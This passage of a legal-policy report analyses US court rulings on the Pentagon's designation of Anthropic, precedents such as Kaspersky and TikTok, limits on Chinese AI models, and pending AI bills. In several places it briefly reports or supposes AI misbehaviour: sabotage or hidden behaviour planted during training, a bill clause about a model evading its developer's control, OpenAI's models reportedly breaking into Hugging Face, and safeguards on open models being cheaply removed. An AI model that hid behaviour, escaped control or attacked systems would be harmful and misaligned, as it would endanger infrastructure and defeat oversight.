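Both statutes let officials exclude a supplier from certain government technology contracts and subcontracts, but neither lets them prohibit contractors from buying the supplier's products for unrelated business.

### The California rulings

Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, seventeen days after Anthropic sued. It suspended both social media orders and the section 3252 designation. She wrote that the "broad punitive measures" could "cripple Anthropic", according to an Associated Press report in beSpacific's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War, Peter B. Hegseth* (2026). The Pentagon could still switch to another AI supplier by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

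On August 27, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of the case, ruling without a trial because the facts that mattered were not in dispute.

To prove First Amendment retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The parties argued mostly about the third element, and Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The Pentagon wrote in its risk memo that the danger had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

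The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term in private. Lin did not believe this. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the disagreement became public.

The government also argued that it has more freedom to respond to a contractor's speech than to a private citizen's. Lin accepted the general principle but thought these measures went well beyond managing a contract. Any customer can stop buying from a company, but the government used its authority to order every agency to boycott Anthropic and to tell thousands of other businesses to do the same.

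On statutory authority, Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and in her view a supplier does not become an "adversary" by insisting on a contract term or asking awkward questions. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. The law required his letters to Congress to discuss less intrusive measures, but they did not. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract.

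Michael's four-page memo was the only analysis behind the designation, and he wrote it on March 2, after Hegseth had announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not, and the government offered none in reply. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use.

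The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version of Claude. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust of the company. The government's own conduct made that distrust hard to believe. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

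Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, because the government had shown no emergency. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she cleared several agencies that had taken no final action.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, has a point, since a commander needs to know in advance whether a tool will work. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy a different tool, which Lin's order allowed, but it does not explain the ban on unrelated business.

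### The appeals court ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the military's AI supply during a war.

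On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, who also wrote the *Changji Esquel* decision on export controls, wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Rao joined it.

The majority concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. It began with Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into its models, both by blocking specific tasks, such as making biological weapons, and by teaching Claude general principles. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation then under way. The majority thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

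This reasoning does not depend on Anthropic having a remote off switch. A developer influences a model before delivering it, and the customer's testing may miss some of the effects. At the argument in May, Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current model or the next one, since "AI three months from now will be totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

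The incidents look less serious in Lin's account. One set of refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor a question. The record does not show what the executive's concern was, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. Lin wanted a concrete reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its models, whereas the majority accepted the Pentagon's uncertainty about how Claude would behave.

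On due process, the majority was satisfied that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and let it contest the exclusion afterwards. The reconsideration was slow, and it was June 4, three months after the designation, when Anthropic told the court that it had received the Pentagon's decision.

The majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety was protected speech and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but disagreed about why the Pentagon excluded it. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept expanding the relationship. Negotiations continued after Amodei published an essay in January calling for safeguards on AI weapons. Officials acted only after Anthropic finally refused the contract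 term. Katsas wrote that Hegseth's insults seldom provide "a sound basis" for judging whether an executive action is lawful, and that the post was mainly about the refusal anyway.

The timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's views alone did not provoke the Pentagon. It is weaker evidence about the role of the public refusal, because Anthropic rejected the term and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same statement. Michael's memo cited both the terms and the press coverage as reasons the risk had risen.

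Judge Henderson dissented. She concluded that the 2018 Act did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not decide the First Amendment claim. At the May argument, she had told Anthropic's lawyer, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department".

The statute's wording partly supports each side. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest a hostile supplier, which was Henderson's concern at the argument. But the definition also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and it omits the word "adversary", on which Lin had relied. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words point to different threats. The most worrying consequence of the majority's reading is how many companies it could cover.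 Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that and an official's doubts are enough, the Pentagon could probably designate any of them. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different designations. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review actions under section 4713, so Lin could not set that designation aside. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on section 3252 or the two social media orders. Its rulings also do not bind federal courts in California, whose decisions are appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

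The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. It cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban, so a defence contractor may still use Claude for its other customers. Even before Lin's first ruling, government lawyers had told her that the section 3252 designation did not cover such work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Civilian agencies may decide for ordinary reasons to stop buying Claude, but those covered by Lin's order may not do so to carry out Trump's instruction.

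The two courts' results are compatible, but their reasoning on retaliation partly conflicts. This is partly because Lin considered all the measures together, including a government-wide ban that a contract dispute with one department does not explain, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the Pentagon's decision about its own suppliers. But Lin also ruled that the Pentagon's designation was itself retaliatory, and on that point the two courts drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events.

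On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

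Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favouring the executive. Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and no decision on the petition is known as of early December, so the September ruling stands.

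Lin's rulings could also be overturned. The government's appeal of the March injunction was on hold at the Ninth Circuit until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it can now go ahead. If the Ninth Circuit adopted Katsas's view of the retaliation claim, Anthropic would still have Lin's findings on section 3252 to defend.

### What the rulings imply for an order against a release

Neither court considered an order against releasing a model, so how the rulings would apply to one is a matter of inference.

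Retaliation may be a developer's most practical constitutional claim. It depends only on what the company has said publicly, so a judge need not accept that releasing a model is speech, as a prior-restraint claim would require. Both courts treated Anthropic's statements about AI safety as protected. Like other constitutional claims, a retaliation claim avoids the limits on court review of export orders. Proving motive is difficult, though. Lin had angry posts from the President and the Secretary as evidence. In his June 12 letter, Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, and no reported part of the letter mentions Anthropic's opinions.

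The D.C. Circuit's ruling would help the government less than it first appears to. Katsas stressed that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon "to continue a contractual relationship" that it considered dangerous, an argument that works when the government is a customer. Commerce is not acting as a customer when it tells a company that it may not serve someone in Toronto. Its position is closer to the one Lin described when she said the government was using its power as a sovereign. The majority's willingness to accept officials' predictions about how an unpredictable technology might behave would still help the government. If a judge gave the same latitude to a prediction about attacks on power grids, the developer would have trouble winning on the facts.

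Whether a thin record hurts the government in court depends partly on whether the Administrative Procedure Act applies. The Act applied to the section 3252 designation, so Lin could examine Michael's memo closely. It mostly does not apply to export orders, so a judge might never ask whether Commerce had tested Fable 5 before it acted. If Congress created a power to block releases and left those decisions open to ordinary judicial review, officials would need to do their analysis before announcing a decision.

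The rulings also differ on notice. Under Lin's approach, the government would have to hear from a developer before acting unless it could show a specific emergency. A working attack that used the model against hospitals would probably qualify, but a general reference to national security would not. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, a prompt explanation and a hearing afterwards might be enough.

Officials could face a further problem if they use both kinds of measure against one company. In March the Pentagon objected that Anthropic had too much control over what Claude would refuse to do. In June Commerce cut off access to two models after officials decided the safeguards on one of them were too weak. Both concerns can be sincere, since the military and the public need different things from a model. But a judge looking for a hidden motive, as Lin was, would probably want the government to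 explain why the two concerns are consistent.

The choice of court could matter as much as the arguments. Lin blocked the measures within 17 days, while the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to reach a final ruling, even on an expedited schedule. The June export order lasted 18 days, so a ruling that took six months would have come after it ended.

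## Restrictions on Chinese AI models and other foreign software

US officials have firmer legal ground when restricting software from a foreign adversary. In 2024 the Commerce Department forced a Russian antivirus company out of the US market. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US. Both products relied on a continuing connection to their makers. A Chinese AI model needs no such connection once a US company has downloaded it, so these precedents are harder to apply.

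### The rules on technology from foreign adversaries

President Trump signed Executive Order 13873 in May 2019 under IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind many US sanctions. The order lets the Commerce Department block transactions in information and communications technology if the supplier is owned by, controlled by or under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. "Transactions" include installing and using a product as well as buying or importing it.

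The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Final determination prohibiting Russian Kaspersky software* (2024) lists the dangers that justify action: sabotage or subversion of US communications technology, catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, and any other unacceptable risk to national security. Officials therefore have a legal power they can use when a foreign product in a power company's network poses such a danger.

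The detailed rules are now in 15 C.F.R. part 791. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024) replaced the interim procedures used since January 2021 with final ones. Officials must consider the threat, the vulnerability it exploits and whether anything short of a ban would reduce the risk, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024).

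### The Kaspersky ban

Kaspersky, a Moscow-based antivirus company, was the first target. The Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal agencies to remove the company's products in 2017. The 2024 ban went much further because it covered private customers. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products* that Commerce had never used this power before.

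The Kaspersky case took almost three years. The Justice Department referred it to Commerce in August 2021, and Commerce sent Kaspersky a subpoena the following May and met the company twice. Commerce consulted other agencies, then gave Kaspersky a provisional decision in October 2023. Kaspersky replied in writing in January 2024 and proposed ways to reduce the risk. Commerce signed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) on June 14. Kaspersky had much more notice than Anthropic, which says it received a 90-minute warning.

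Commerce gave three grounds:

- Russian law requires Kaspersky to help the security services when they ask, which the company did not dispute.
- Antivirus software has access to everything on a computer, so Kaspersky's staff could collect sensitive data.
- The company could install malicious software, or withhold updates from chosen customers to leave them open to attack.

Kaspersky offered to change its US operations and staffing, but Commerce replied that employees in Russia would still have access to the systems. The company also pointed to its internal data rules, but Commerce said Kaspersky's leaders could change them at will.

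Commerce's published reasoning describes what Russia could make Kaspersky do but cites no occasion when Kaspersky had done it. Judge Lin wanted more than that before she would accept that Anthropic might sabotage its models. The difference is defensible because a hostile government had legal power over Kaspersky and none had it over Anthropic. But Commerce's detailed answers to Kaspersky are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge how good they were.

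Starting July 20, 2024, the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from signing new US customers and, as of September 29, from sending updates. People who kept using the software faced no legal penalty, according to JD Supra. But the loss of updates gave them good reason to stop, because an antivirus program without updates soon fails to recognise new attacks.

### TikTok v. Garland

In 2020, Trump tried to ban TikTok under IEEPA, but two federal district courts blocked the restrictions, partly because of the law's exception for informational materials. Congress then passed a separate law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of April 2024. It barred app stores and internet hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by January 19, 2025. The Act also let the President add other apps under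 foreign adversary control after giving public notice and reporting to Congress.

In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court upheld the law as applied to TikTok on January 17, 2025, a week after hearing the case, and no justice dissented. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to a law about who owns a company.

The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, the more lenient test that Judge Richey had used for encryption code, even though courts are usually suspicious of a law that singles out one speaker. It chose this test because Congress's concern about data collection had nothing to do with what people said on TikTok. About 170 million Americans used the app, and the government feared that China could use their data for spying or blackmail.

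TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data and that Congress could have chosen a milder measure, such as limits on data sharing. The Court gave the government's "informed judgment" substantial respect, accepting that officials often have to predict foreign threats from incomplete evidence. Under intermediate scrutiny, Congress did not have to choose the mildest measure that might work.

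The government also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw, but the majority did not rely on that. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, approved of the omission. He wrote that "covert content manipulation" to one person could be "editorial discretion" to another.

The Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its ruling, which depended on TikTok's size, its exposure to Chinese control and the amount of sensitive data it collected. A law aimed at another speaker would need its own analysis. The justices also said that new technology and the short time they had to decide called for caution.

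Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. In January 2026 a joint venture in which ByteDance holds less than a fifth took over TikTok's US business.

The ruling would help the government defend a ban on a Chinese chatbot app that collects large amounts of American data. The 2024 Act may not cover such an app, because it applies to services where users can see what others post, and most chatbot conversations are private. The ruling helps much less with a model that a US company runs on its own servers, because no data needs to reach China. If Congress banned the model because its answers follow the Communist Party's line, the ban would be based on content and face strict scrutiny. The developer in China probably could not invoke the First Amendment, but American users could. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office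 in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

### DeepSeek on government and infrastructure systems

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a chatbot app and the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Several governments restricted it within weeks.

| Place | What the authorities did | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | The privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Data protection |
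| Taiwan, January 2025 | The digital ministry told public agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use it | Security |
| Australia, February 2025 | The government ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems | Security |
| South Korea, February 2025 | Several ministries and the state nuclear power company blocked it on their computers | Security |
| South Korea, February 2025 | The privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended | Data protection |
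| United States, December 2025 | Congress barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using it | Security |

A company can often fix a data-protection problem. South Koreans could download DeepSeek's app again in late April 2025, after the company revised its privacy policy. In Italy, DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator found this answer completely inadequate.

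A security objection based on Chinese jurisdiction is much harder to answer than one based on a technical flaw, as Kaspersky found with Russian jurisdiction. A US congressional report on DeepSeek raised both concerns. Chinese law can require the company to hand over user data, and the app sent much of its data unencrypted, which let hackers intercept it, according to CyberScoop. DeepSeek could encrypt the data, but it could not exempt itself from Chinese law. The report conceded that the extent of data transmission to China was unconfirmed.

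The US restriction comes from section 1532 of the annual defence act for 2026. It names DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer, and covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more broadly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the defence secretary can grant waivers case by case, for example for scientific research. The law firm Freshfields warns contractors that they will have to investigate where an AI system came from and who owns its developer.

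That investigation can be difficult. According to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that its latest product was based on a Moonshot model. A defence contractor could easily buy an American tool without knowing that it contained a Chinese model. Commerce had the same concern about Kaspersky, whose software other companies sold under their own names.

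### The November 2026 proposal

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, called for much wider limits. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the chairs' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from "sensitive critical infrastructure functions". They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and a national effort to build American open-weight models. None of these proposals binds a company unless Congress or an agency adopts it.

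The evidence of adoption comes mainly from three companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one model, part of a larger system, could take six months.

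These figures show that Chinese models are useful to large American companies and can be slow to remove, but not that any power company or hospital uses one to run equipment. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accepted that US hosting greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Little of the data-collection argument that succeeded against TikTok therefore applies to models hosted this way.

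The chairs are also concerned about dependence on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares them to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small US carriers kept buying after an official warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. The committees expect models to be harder to remove, because developers can adapt and rename them and build them into other products. They also warn that ordinary tests may miss security problems in a model's behaviour.

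The comparison with Huawei is reasonable for new versions of Chinese models, since a developer could raise its prices or stop releasing weights. The comparison is weaker for a copy a company already has, because neither the developer nor Beijing can switch it off remotely. The risk of hidden behaviour is a better reason to keep Chinese models out of a power company's control systems. A flaw planted during training could stay in the model wherever it runs, and a utility could avoid that risk by choosing another model for those systems.

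### Other proposals and the objections to them

In June 2025 Moolenaar and the Select Committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries. According to MeriTalk, the bill exempts uses that Congress and the White House budget office approve. More than a year later, the November report still called for restrictions on federal contract work.

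The administration has considered going further. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open-weight models under its powers over technology supply chains. The White House considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped both plans. Interest revived in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

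Commerce also considered putting Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which Axios says would effectively cut off US access without a licence. That claim probably overstates the effect on models that anyone can download. The list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, and downloading a free model usually doesn't involve sending the company anything controlled. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was already on the list when it released one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

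That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for companies that copy American models through large-scale covert distillation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration was trying to punish such copying without restricting open-weight models in general. By August, its policy on Chinese open models was "far from resolved", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

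David Sacks, the White House adviser who had defended the June order against Anthropic, opposed a ban. He wrote that the leading developers of closed models "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that those companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every few months. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not discussed banning Chinese open models with officials. If competitors did lobby for a ban, the security concerns could still be sound, but officials would have more reason to check them independently.

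Users' main objection is cost. The Chinese state-run Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes experts who say restrictions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the House chairs concede that US developers offer no open-weight alternative with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so barring such companies from Chinese models would take little direct revenue from the developers.

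### What a government can still do after a release

Uko (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an outright US ban nearly impossible to enforce. The Commerce Department made installed Kaspersky software less useful by stopping its updates, but a downloaded model keeps working without them, so the government has to act against the people who buy, host or use it.

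Government purchases are the easiest to control, because an agency can ban Chinese models in its contracts and require suppliers to disclose which models they use. The agency still has to decide how much an American company must change a Chinese model before the model stops counting as Chinese, and suppliers may not know which models are inside the tools they buy.

A rule for hosting companies would affect many more users, because most organisations cannot afford to run the largest models themselves. Congress took this approach with TikTok by placing the duty on app stores and hosts. But a company can run a smaller model on its own machines, and officials may then have no payment to a foreign developer or connection abroad to detect.

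Commerce could also try to ban the use of certain models in water or power systems under Executive Order 13873. It might argue that the order applies for the same reason it gave in its Kaspersky decision, which relied partly on a Russian company's ownership of the software's intellectual property. Chinese developers likewise keep rights in models that they give away. But Commerce would need to show a risk that remains when the model runs offline, whereas most of its case against Kaspersky depended on the company's continuing access to customers' computers. It would also have to deal with IEEPA's exception for informational materials, and the Kaspersky ban exempted services that were "purely informational or educational".

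All of these measures protect an organisation from the model it uses, but they do little against an attacker who uses the same model. The House chairs cite reports that hackers used an open-source Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. A ban on Chinese AI inside those banks would not have stopped the hackers from using the tool.

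Attackers also have stronger models available. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. The House report says anyone can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Hospitals and utilities therefore have to fix their software whether or not the federal government bans the model.

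## What Congress and US states have authorised

Congress has not passed a law that expressly lets an agency block an American AI model because the model is dangerous, though it has passed laws against TikTok and against Chinese AI in Pentagon systems. Several 2026 proposals would create that power, but none is known to have become law by early December. Legislators in California and New York voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster, but neither ban took effect.

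### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby. The bill would largely settle the main legal dispute about the June order against Anthropic by adding "remote access" to the transactions that export law covers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

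The bill's supporters talked mostly about chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced US chips can rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. During the debate, the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, called this a major loophole (Congressional Record, 2026).

The wording covers far more than chips. It applies to any "foreign person", although one cosponsor, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that remote access meant access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The text would cover a Canadian developer in Toronto, and apparently also a German engineer in Ohio whose prompts go to a server in Virginia, since the user and the item only have to be in different places.

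If this bill had been law in June, Commerce would have had a much better case, though it would still have had to show that Fable 5 was an item under the Act. The bill would give developers little extra protection. Commerce would have to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations, but not about an "is informed" letter to one company, because such a letter is not a regulation. Export decisions would also stay exempt from most court review.

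The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee, which is not known to have acted on it. David McCormick's Senate version has been in the same committee since December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Two days after Trump signed the June executive order on voluntary reviews, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists four other House members who joined them.

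The draft would make large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire outside auditors to check it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre, would license the auditors but not the models. A developer that broke the disclosure rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day, and federal or state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction. But the draft would give officials no direct power to stop a release because a model was too dangerous.

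Two other provisions of the draft would help defenders. Large developers would have to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work. The law on sharing information about cyber threats would be extended to 2035. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse probably depends on that law.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but opposed passing it as written. Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's precautions inadequate. The draft would also have overridden, for three years, every state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock would have accepted a narrower override that replaced state rules on catastrophic risk with stronger federal ones.

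The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced in July, comes close to that trade. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill had five original cosponsors, including Trahan. Its preemption clause covers only catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

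### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The June draft did not include this power. The July bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

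A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must have done at least one of three things:

- given help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
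- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not mention critical infrastructure. An attack on hospitals would count if it hurt enough people or damaged enough property, but thousands of cancelled appointments, like those WannaCry caused in England, would not count on their own.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer could then request a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the government would have to share the information behind the order and prove its case. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis. It would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it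 only with a new finding.

These rules would have required Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain the danger in June and state the conditions for lifting the order. They might not have allowed Anthropic to go to court sooner, because judges could hear only constitutional claims until the secretary issued a final order, and the June controls lasted 18 days.

The bill would also make it harder to assess Anthropic's main defence, that other public models could find the same flaws, because a court would have to reconcile two provisions. The first counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But the second, an exclusion for public information, applies only if people can get the information from a source other than an AI model.

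Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. The section would rule out much of what happened in June, but Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, and officials could argue that this was a different ground, which the section would not cover.

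These terms may change. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. House leaders had been slow to take up AI bills. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### The Senate talks and other proposals

Senate negotiators considered a broader power. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on September 11 that they were debating whether to make companies responsible for designing safe AI products. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override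 state AI laws.

Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. Cruz said they were about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. A final bill limited to those threats might not cover a model whose main danger was hacking. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. In October the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, released her own principles, which included a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

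| Proposal | What officials could block | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use by foreigners without a licence | Passed the House; in a Senate committee |
| Great American AI Act | No release directly, though courts could enforce its disclosure rules | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release or internal use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July; revision under way in November |
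| Ted Lieu's "kill switch" bill | A model's operation in certain emergencies, by order of the Department of Homeland Security | Announced in July |
| Senate talks | The release of certain models judged unsafe | No published text in mid-September |

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes Lieu's proposal, which came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

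None of these would create a full licensing system. An older Senate bill, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, comes closer. It would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

A bill that passed both chambers might still not become law. Trump said in September that the government already had enough tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, took this to suggest that he would not sign new AI rules.

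### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use consumer-protection law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without any statute about AI. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations and had reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. A subpoena only gathers evidence, so neither step means that the companies broke the law.

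A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A developer that advertised strong safeguards while knowing they failed could be liable, but one that published the weaknesses would face much less legal risk. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The unfairness test is closer to a safety rule, but it is still an awkward way to protect a power company from an attacker who uses someone else's model.

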